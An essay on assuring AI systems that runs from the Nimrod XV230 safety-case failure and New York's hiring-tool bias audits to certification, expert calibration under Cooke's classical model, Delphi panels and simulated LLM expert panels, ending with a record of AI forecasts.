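On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies the likely cause as fuel that overflowed during refuelling and met a hot air duct. The flaw had been in the design for decades.

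The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A safety case is supposed to make people think about a particular machine, so it should be the opposite of a checklist. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence compiled the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

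BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave traced all this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He found that this assumption reduced the safety case to a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

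Using "tickbox" as a criticism is slightly unfair to checklists. A checklist with the single item "no hazard remains open", answered honestly, would have stopped the sign-off in 2004. But no checklist would have caught the mistake of classifying H73 as tolerable, because the entry had been filled in. Someone who understood fuel and hot pipes had to review that classification and disagree with it. They had a reason to do so after a similar duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

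Haddon-Cave judged with hindsight that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash, and nobody can test that claim. It is more believable than most such claims, though, because the fatal hazard had already been identified and given a number.

Aerossurance reports that Haddon-Cave found defects in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, not only the Nimrod's. These included documents written to give the desired answer, and audits that tended to examine how people had produced a safety case instead of what was in it. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned of a "false comfort" in compliance, which can draw attention to the process and away from the problem. An AI developer with a very long safety document and a good record so far is in much the same position as the Nimrod team.

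### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a short legal checklist for AI. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion in the city, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent.

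The audit is a calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it is 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

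As a rule of thumb, US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool could reject everyone over fifty and get perfect ratios. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

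Even within these limits, missing data can make the ratio unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had posted by early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked sex or race data for some applicants. Suppose another 50 people in the example did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27. If the tool advanced them instead, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

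In audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to have all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers who lack enough real data may use test data, and some auditors who used test data took the applicants' scores from a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for all groups, whatever the tool does, so a far more biased tool would have got the same result. The employer can still point to a completed audit, but under Jacovi and Miller's causal test for warranted trust, that audit gives nobody a reason to trust the tool.

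Most employers did not post an audit. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12. The sample consisted largely of firms that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

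About 95% of employers had no posted audit, but Wright and colleagues show that outsiders can't tell how many of them broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore be exempt because its managers say they give the score less weight, even if another employer using the same software is covered. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

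Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding bad results but does not prove it. Gerchick and colleagues collected more audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results are closer than they look, because an audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

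In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff also rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

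The 17 instances of potential non-compliance involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a seller of these bias audits. The word "potential" matters because DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all 17 fully, though it agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. On the other hand, researchers had already identified the 32 companies as publishing audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted nothing.

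### The case for fixed rules

A defender of checklists could use much of this evidence. Local Law 144 is weakest where it leaves the most to discretion, which is in letting employers decide for themselves whether it applies. A cruder rule covering all software that scores or ranks applicants would catch some harmless tools, but employers would find it much harder to argue that the law didn't apply to them. The DCWP staff who missed so much had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for reviewing cases but did not use it, and they did not consult the city's own technology office.

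An assurer with discretion to weigh everything can forgive a gap in a large client's documents and fail a small client for the same gap. The assurer can give sensible reasons for both decisions, so an outsider reading the file may not be able to tell a considered exception from a favour or a prejudice the assurer has never noticed. With a fixed list, anybody can see the exception. Discretion also doesn't necessarily make the assurer more accurate, since simple statistical rules match or beat experts at many kinds of prediction.

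Checklists are also easier to enforce. Under Local Law 144, New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, and a tribunal can quickly establish that an audit is missing. It would be much harder to fine an employer because its audit wasn't thoughtful enough.

The hospital can learn far more from a failed checklist item than from a passed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98 of every 100 sound developers can produce a procedure for going back to the previous version, and so can 70 of every 100 unsound ones. If the hospital starts with even odds that a developer is sound, a tick raises the probability only to 98 ÷ 168, or about 58%, while a missing procedure lowers it to 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%.

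A pass also becomes less informative over time. Once the checklist is public, unsound developers can buy a template, and perhaps 95 in 100 of them will have the required document. A tick then raises the hospital's confidence that a developer is sound from 50% to just under 51%. This suggests using checklists to catch problems that are serious in themselves, such as an open hazard or an untested version, and leaving the assurer to judge whether the material provided is good enough.

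### Certificates and conformity marks

The referral system's developer is more likely to offer the hospital a certificate than a completed checklist. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certification body examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the management system meets the standard and operates in practice. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance visit each year.

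A valid certificate is evidence that the developer has a working process for finding and handling AI risks within the certificate's scope. It does not show that any product meets a particular error rate. The developer could assess its risks as required, record that the system misfiles three urgent letters in a hundred, have an authorised manager accept that risk, and keep its certificate. The hospital should also check the scope, because the certificate might cover a different division from the one that built the referral system.

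A certificate is also only as reliable as the body that issued it. National accreditation bodies check certifiers, but accreditation for this standard is recent. In September 2025 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, reported that a first group of seven certification bodies was close to completing the process, with 12 more behind them. If one of these bodies issued a certificate before then, it did so without UKAS accreditation for this standard.

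Conformity assessment under the European Union's AI Act focuses more directly on the product. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. The system needs a new assessment if the developer later modifies it substantially.

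Who assesses a system depends on the product. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the developer checks its own quality system and technical documents, with no outside examiner. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do this work. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws require, often with a notified body. A referral-sorting system sold in the EU could well fall into this last group.

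A developer's self-assessment is not assurance in the IAASB's sense, because the developer and the assurer are the same party. The declaration still has some value, since the developer takes legal responsibility for it and authorities can demand the documents. It is odd that New York requires an employer to pay an independent auditor for a narrow calculation, while the EU lets the developer of the same hiring tool assess itself on much broader questions.

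The Act's requirements also leave a lot open. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no number for referral letters or anything else. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a developer that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption by itself.

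The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, partly because the standards were not ready. A hospital that receives a declaration of conformity should ask which rules the developer made it under and whether anyone outside the company examined the evidence.

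### Between list and judgement

Some instruments keep part of a checklist's structure but make the user think, and the simplest is an open question. In research reported in the Journal of Accountancy, auditors who had to develop their own fraud risk factors by answering open-ended questions outperformed auditors who relied on a checklist. At the hospital, asking "How could an urgent letter end up in the routine pile?" might lead an assurer to the scanner that drops second pages, which a general checklist for AI systems would probably not mention. Haddon-Cave recommended similar questions, including "What if?" and "Can you show me?", and wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" and keep them short. But the answers to open questions depend on who is asking, so the hospital could no longer compare its five suppliers line by line.

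A maturity matrix is a more structured tool than a checklist. Each row covers a topic and the columns describe increasingly good practice, so the assurer picks a level instead of ticking a box. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a matrix with four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Its topics range from the reason for building the system to monitoring it in use. The assurer grades each topic twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome, and also interviews people in different roles and collects data, code and documents.

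One row concerns how the system will fit into an organisation's existing work. A team that has never considered how people do the task today is lagging. A team that has the organisation's agreement on how the system will fit in is industry-leading, or intermediate if it could usefully have consulted more people or documents. These ratings are more informative than a tick for "workflow considered", but they also require judgement, because two assurers could easily disagree about whether a developer that interviewed six clinicians should have interviewed ten.

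At the end, the assurer gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, so an assurer who could not see enough must report that instead of giving a middling grade. The other three range from failing to meet baseline expectations to meeting the best current practice. Kim and colleagues weight all the topics equally, which is hard to defend in the hospital's case, because a referral system's excellent fit with the clinic's routine does not make up for a near absence of testing on children's letters.

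Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. For a tool that labels business documents at a large company, they interviewed four employees. For a system that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, they interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. They also spent about ten minutes presenting the method to each of six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, and asked for their opinions. The researchers report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations, and able to find problems specific to each system.

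This evidence is still early. The researchers drafted the matrix partly from the first set of interviews, then applied it to the same tool, which the company had already withdrawn from use. They carried out both trials themselves. Under their method, an assurer should hear from affected communities, among others. For a housing system, those are the people waiting for a home, but the researchers interviewed nobody in that role in either trial. The experts were judging a presentation, and the researchers had found them through professional contacts.

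Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their evidence as exploratory and think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time. A simpler test would be to plant a known fault in a system and have two assurers grade it independently. If one grades the testing as basic and the other as industry-leading, or if neither finds the fault, the four levels are no more reliable than a tick on a checklist.

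## When expert judgement can be relied on

A test with a planted fault would measure both whether the assurers agree and whether either of them is right. Psychologists have run comparable tests on other professions since the 1950s, and the experts have often done badly. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) describes this in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* and asks what the word "expert" can mean if experts differ that much.

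### The case against experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways to turn the facts of a case into a prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, as when a consultant reads a referral letter and marks it urgent. In the mechanical method, a formula or another fixed procedure produces the answer, such as a scoring sheet that gives two points for weight loss and three for bleeding.

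Paul Meehl's 1954 book compared clinical prediction, which relies on expert judgement, with mechanical prediction, which uses a formula. It covered about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists predicting things like academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the psychologists had, but were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a comparison of 136 studies, on subjects including throat infections, suicide attempts and job turnover. Kahneman and Klein (2009) summarise the results in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies and the clinical method in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Meehl wrote in a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that the newer evidence had "tended overwhelmingly"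 to agree with the old.

In nearly half the studies the experts did as well as the formula, and the formulas were often wrong too, so people who cite these results as proof that experts are useless go too far. But a formula is usually cheaper than an expert, which favours the formula when the two do equally well.

The experts seem to lose mainly because they are inconsistent. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to estimate how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage probably came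 from treating the same profile the same way every time.

An assurance firm could use this result without replacing its assurers. Once an assurer had graded a few dozen developers, a colleague could fit a formula to the grades and look at the cases where the formula and the assurer differ most. In some of these cases the assurer will have noticed something unusual, and in others the assurer will have graded less carefully than usual.

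Replacing the assurer with a formula is harder. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs before anyone should rely on it: confidence that it includes the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. Banks meet these requirements for personal loans, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers. Nobody has a record of several hundred assured AI systems that shows which ones later harmed people. Even if somebody compiled one, many of the systems in it would be obsolete.

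### A regular environment and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In their account, skilled intuition is recognizing that something in the situation matches a pattern in memory. It can develop only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

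Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through particular incidents and found a range of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share price, the price would already reflect it. The political experts Tetlock studied also failed it. Their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

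In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease to the people he suspected and made his hunches look correct.

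AI assurance is a collection of different tasks, and they meet the two conditions to very different degrees. Rough ratings for some of the judgements in the hospital's case, with one from frontier AI for comparison, might look like this:

| Judgement | How regular is it? | When does the assurer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Did test letters also appear in the training data? | Very | Within hours, by searching for duplicates |
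| Is this referral urgent? | Fairly | Weeks later, if somebody passes on the diagnosis |
| Will clinicians notice when the system is wrong? | Somewhat | Months later, if the clinic keeps records |
| Will the next version be as safe as this one? | Hard to say | After the next version has been in use |
| Will a frontier model help someone carry out a major cyberattack? | Barely | Years later, or never |

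Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be expert on "hard" data such as the money customers owe, but much weaker on signs of fraud. Their only source for this example is a personal communication from another researcher, James Shanteau, though it fits the trouble that auditors had in the checklist experiments. A hospital should be wary of a general claim that an assurer is "experienced in AI", because an assurer who is excellent at finding duplicated test letters may have no special skill at predicting what tired clinicians will do.

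Feedback is a problem even for the more regular tasks. On the audit risk figures used earlier, nearly 8% of clean opinions would be wrong, so an assurer who issues ten a year would average less than one such mistake a year and might never hear about it. The feedback is also one-sided. If an assurer fails a system and the hospital doesn't buy it, nobody learns whether it would have been safe. If the assurer passes the system and the clinic never reviews the letters filed as routine, the lack of reported errors looks like success. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so doing more engagements won't help with the last row of the table.

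Firms can create some of the missing feedback. They could plant faults in practice systems, or give trainees the file of a system known to have failed, mixed in with files of systems that worked well for years. Trainees would find out the same afternoon whether they were right. This would train assurers to find known kinds of fault, which is most of their normal work, but it wouldn't show whether they can recognise a new kind.

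An assurer's confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. A developer's file may contain a test report, a risk register, a slide deck and a management statement that all agree because they rely on the same test run. An assurer who reads all four will probably feel more certain than one who reads only the test report, even though the other three documents add no new evidence.

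A number seen early can also distort judgement. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 later estimate a far higher average price than people first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect the estimates to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the two starting figures, and people deny that the first number affected them. Reading the developer's error rate can influence an assurer in the same way. A simple precaution is for the assurer to write down an estimate of inherent risk before opening the developer's file.

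### How far assessors agree

Agreement between assurers is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody has to know the right answer, but it can be high by chance. If two assurers each independently pass 90% of systems at random, they will agree on 82% of systems on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two assurers with these pass rates agree on 85% of systems, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

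Direct measurements of this kind are hard to find for AI assurance. The nearest equivalent is the review of New York's hiring law, in which city and state officials disagreed widely about the same companies' audits. Both were applying a short legal checklist, but more careful assessors than the city's staff might have come closer to the state's count.

In safety engineering, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real safety arguments in various industries. The interviewees mostly relied on review by colleagues, looking for specific reasons for doubt, and checklists. They were suspicious of quantitative methods and named subjectivity as one of the obstacles to assessing confidence. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, and interviews can show that practitioners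 worry about disagreement but can't measure how much there is.

Their suspicion of numbers has some support. Diemert and colleagues report that two other researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, tried with little success to reproduce the worked examples from several published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Some of the methods also gave implausible results. If specialists cannot reproduce a published example, two assurers applying the same method to a new system are unlikely to get the same answer.

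High agreement among assurers would not show that they are right either. Everyone who signed off the Nimrod's safety case wrongly agreed that the aircraft was safe. To find out which of two assurers to believe, somebody has to compare their judgements with the facts.

### Calibration and Cooke's classical model

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated assurer is 90% sure of each of a hundred claims, about ninety of them should be true. The mathematician Roger Cooke used this idea to build the classical model, a method for combining experts' judgements. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key procedure for decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and mention other uses in public health and aviation safety.

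The experts answer two sets of questions. The first set covers what the client wants to know, and nobody has the answers. The second set contains calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or soon will. For the hospital's system, a calibration question might be, "At another hospital that uses this product, how many of the last hundred referrals did the clinicians mark urgent?"

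For each question, the expert gives three numbers, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers create four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions these ranges will contain, in order, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits that pattern. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

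C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in range i, and sᵢ is the observed share. An empty range adds nothing to the sum. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranges.

Two experts each answer ten questions. For Expert A, the true answers fall 0/5/5/0 across the four ranges. The sum is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45), or 0.105. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.1, and a chi-squared variable exceeds that about 55% of the time, so A scores 0.55. For Expert B, the true answers fall 3/2/2/3, so six are outside the middle two ranges, which should have contained nine in ten. The same calculation gives 15.0, and B scores about 0.002.

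With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, from a result of 1/4/4/1, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer range. This is why A's score of 0.55 looks low for such a good record. A's distance from the maximum means very little, but the gap between A's score and B's 0.002 is significant. The chi-squared formula is only an approximation with so few questions, and the exact calculation is even worse for B. A calibrated expert would have about a one in 7,000 chance of having six or more answers in the outer ranges.

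An expert can be well calibrated just by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which measures how far the expert concentrates probability compared with spreading it evenly over the scale. For one question it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the scale that each range covers. In practice the scale runs slightly beyond the experts' lowest and highest answers, but here it runs from 0 to 100 to keep the sums simple. Somebody who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero. Expert A answers 20, 40 and 70, which scores 0.39. Expert B answers 38, 42 and 46, which scores 1.96. An expert's overall score is the average across the questions, and in this example each expert is about equally precise on all ten.

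The weight is the product of the two scores, if the calibration score is above a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get no weight.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 0/5/5/0 | 3/2/2/3 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.39 | 1.96 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.004 |
| Share of the weight, no cut-off | 98% | 2% |
| Share of the weight, cut-off at 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

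B is five times as informative as A and would probably sound like the better expert in a meeting. But calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so calibration mostly determines the product of the two. The software usually sets the cut-off by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the combined panel the best score. With this rule, an expert's best long-run strategy is to report honest ranges.

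Real experts often look like B. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. In a typical panel, the best expert's calibration score was hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. Governments and other organisations had chosen these specialists to advise them, and nothing suggests that people who assess AI would do better.

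### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weights should do well on the questions used to calculate them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when they scored both on those same questions. A harder test would use the questions the client cares about, but their answers seldom become known, which is why the client asked experts.

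Researchers split the calibration questions to test the panel on questions that weren't used to set the weights. With ten questions, they can set the weights on eight, test the panel on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Colson and Cooke used about 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and averaged the results. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The performance-weighted panel's combined score was typically 1.44 times the equally weighted panel's, down from 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the panel.

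The source of that advantage matters more to an assurer than its size. On new questions, the weighted panel won because its ranges were about twice as informative, although its calibration score was only about three-quarters of the equal panel's. Colson and Cooke regard this loss of calibration as small, given how widely these scores vary between experts. That is fair for many purposes, but the hospital may prefer a wide range that covers the worst case to a narrower one that is slightly overconfident, and then equal weights would be the safer choice.

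Critics have found less support for performance weights. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested the panel on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

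Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In a coin-tossing example, one expert says the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the panel's estimate is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, which raises the panel's estimate for heads to 0.68. The panel is then tested on the missing tail, to which it gives a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, these errors make the panel look about a hundred times worse than it is.

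The argument is sound, though a milder version of the same bias should affect any split, including Colson and Cooke's. A harder problem is that Cooke invented the method, and the main evidence for it uses his own scoring rule. In one test that avoided the rule, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues compared the middle estimates, and the weighted panel's was closer to the truth in 74% of cases. They made 75 million comparisons, but they reused the same few hundred questions, so the result is weaker evidence than that total implies. Different researchers' programs have also given different answers for the same studies. The evidence favours performance weights by a modest margin on average, and Colson and Cooke themselves suggest that equal weights may be better for a study where the advantage disappears on new questions.

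The calibration questions also have to resemble the real ones. An assurer who can predict how many letters a clinic marks urgent hasn't shown that they can predict whether a developer will withdraw a faulty product. Good calibration questions are possible for much ordinary assurance work, such as predicting how much an error rate will change between versions, but they are nearly impossible to write for rare disasters, where clients most want expert advice.

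### Delphi and other group methods

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. This continues for several rounds or until the answers are close together. The method doesn't need questions with known answers. Since the experts don't argue face to face, a senior partner has less chance to silence a junior tester who has read the logs.

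Delphi can produce agreement without accuracy. The junior tester may be the only one who is right, but move towards the middle after seeing from the summary that everybody else disagrees. The classical model keeps the disagreement and scores the experts to estimate whose answers deserve more trust, but it takes more preparation, and some experts dislike being scored. Colson and Cooke report "mostly passive" resistance to the idea. A firm could combine the two by using a Delphi round to share information and then weighting the final answers by each person's record.

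Forecasting tournaments take performance weighting to an extreme. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had more than 3,000 ordinary people make predictions about current events, then selected a small group of "superforecasters" based on their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving about 98% of the participants a weight of zero.

How a group combines its estimates can matter as much as how it collects them. Suppose one assurer thinks the system misfiles between 1% and 3% of urgent letters, and another thinks it misfiles between 11% and 13%. If the coordinator averages the ends of the ranges, the result is 6% to 8%, a precise answer that both assurers consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a wide distribution with a peak at each assurer's estimate, which shows that the two disagree and that somebody should find out why. Averaging the ends of ranges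 is common, but in 18 of the 33 studies it produced ranges that were statistically inaccurate at the usual 5% level.

Klein's "premortem" produces a list of reasons a plan might fail rather than a number. A team about to commit to a plan imagines that it has already failed disastrously. Everybody spends two minutes writing down why, and then each person reads out a reason, starting with the leader. People tend to produce more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, and a junior member can voice a doubt without seeming disloyal. An assurance team could do this the day before signing an opinion, when the pressure to stop asking questions is strongest. It takes half an hour and might well reveal the dropped second pages.

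### Language models as simulated experts

Panels of experts are slow and expensive, and some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wanted probabilities for claims about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. One claim was that a developer would take its system offline within a day of learning that it was no longer safe. No test can settle this in advance, because it depends on what executives would do when a shutdown would cost them money.

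A Delphi exercise used 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy was told to play one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and the model was set to give unusually varied answers. After each round, every simulated expert received a summary of the others' estimates. The exercise stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

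The method was tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the trial. The simulated panel had a better calibration score than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent news. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If further tests confirm this pattern, an assurer could send the questions with the most disagreement to people.

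Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, so part of its advantage in calibration may not reflect better forecasting. A fuller comparison would also measure how well each group separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

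Fifty copies of one model also provide less evidence than fifty independent experts, because the copies tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula would make the whole panel equivalent to fewer than two independent people. Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers stayed steady between rounds, which rewards consistency whether or not the answers are right. They could easily have used the Metaculus questions to calculate Cooke's weights, which measure accuracy directly.

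A current model would probably forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, so these results are weak evidence of what simulated panels could do in late 2026. The harder problem is that the 100 questions were about general news. Barrett and colleagues treated the results as preliminary support for using the panel on cyber misuse, but forecasting elections or company news well doesn't show that a panel can predict how an AI developer would behave in an emergency. They suggest mixing people and models, which at least adds knowledge from a different source.

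### The record of AI forecasts

Some formal predictions about AI can now be compared with what happened. LEAP is a forecasting panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in 2025, reviewed 18 months of predictions from LEAP and elsewhere. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

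| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: a three-hour "time horizon" at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
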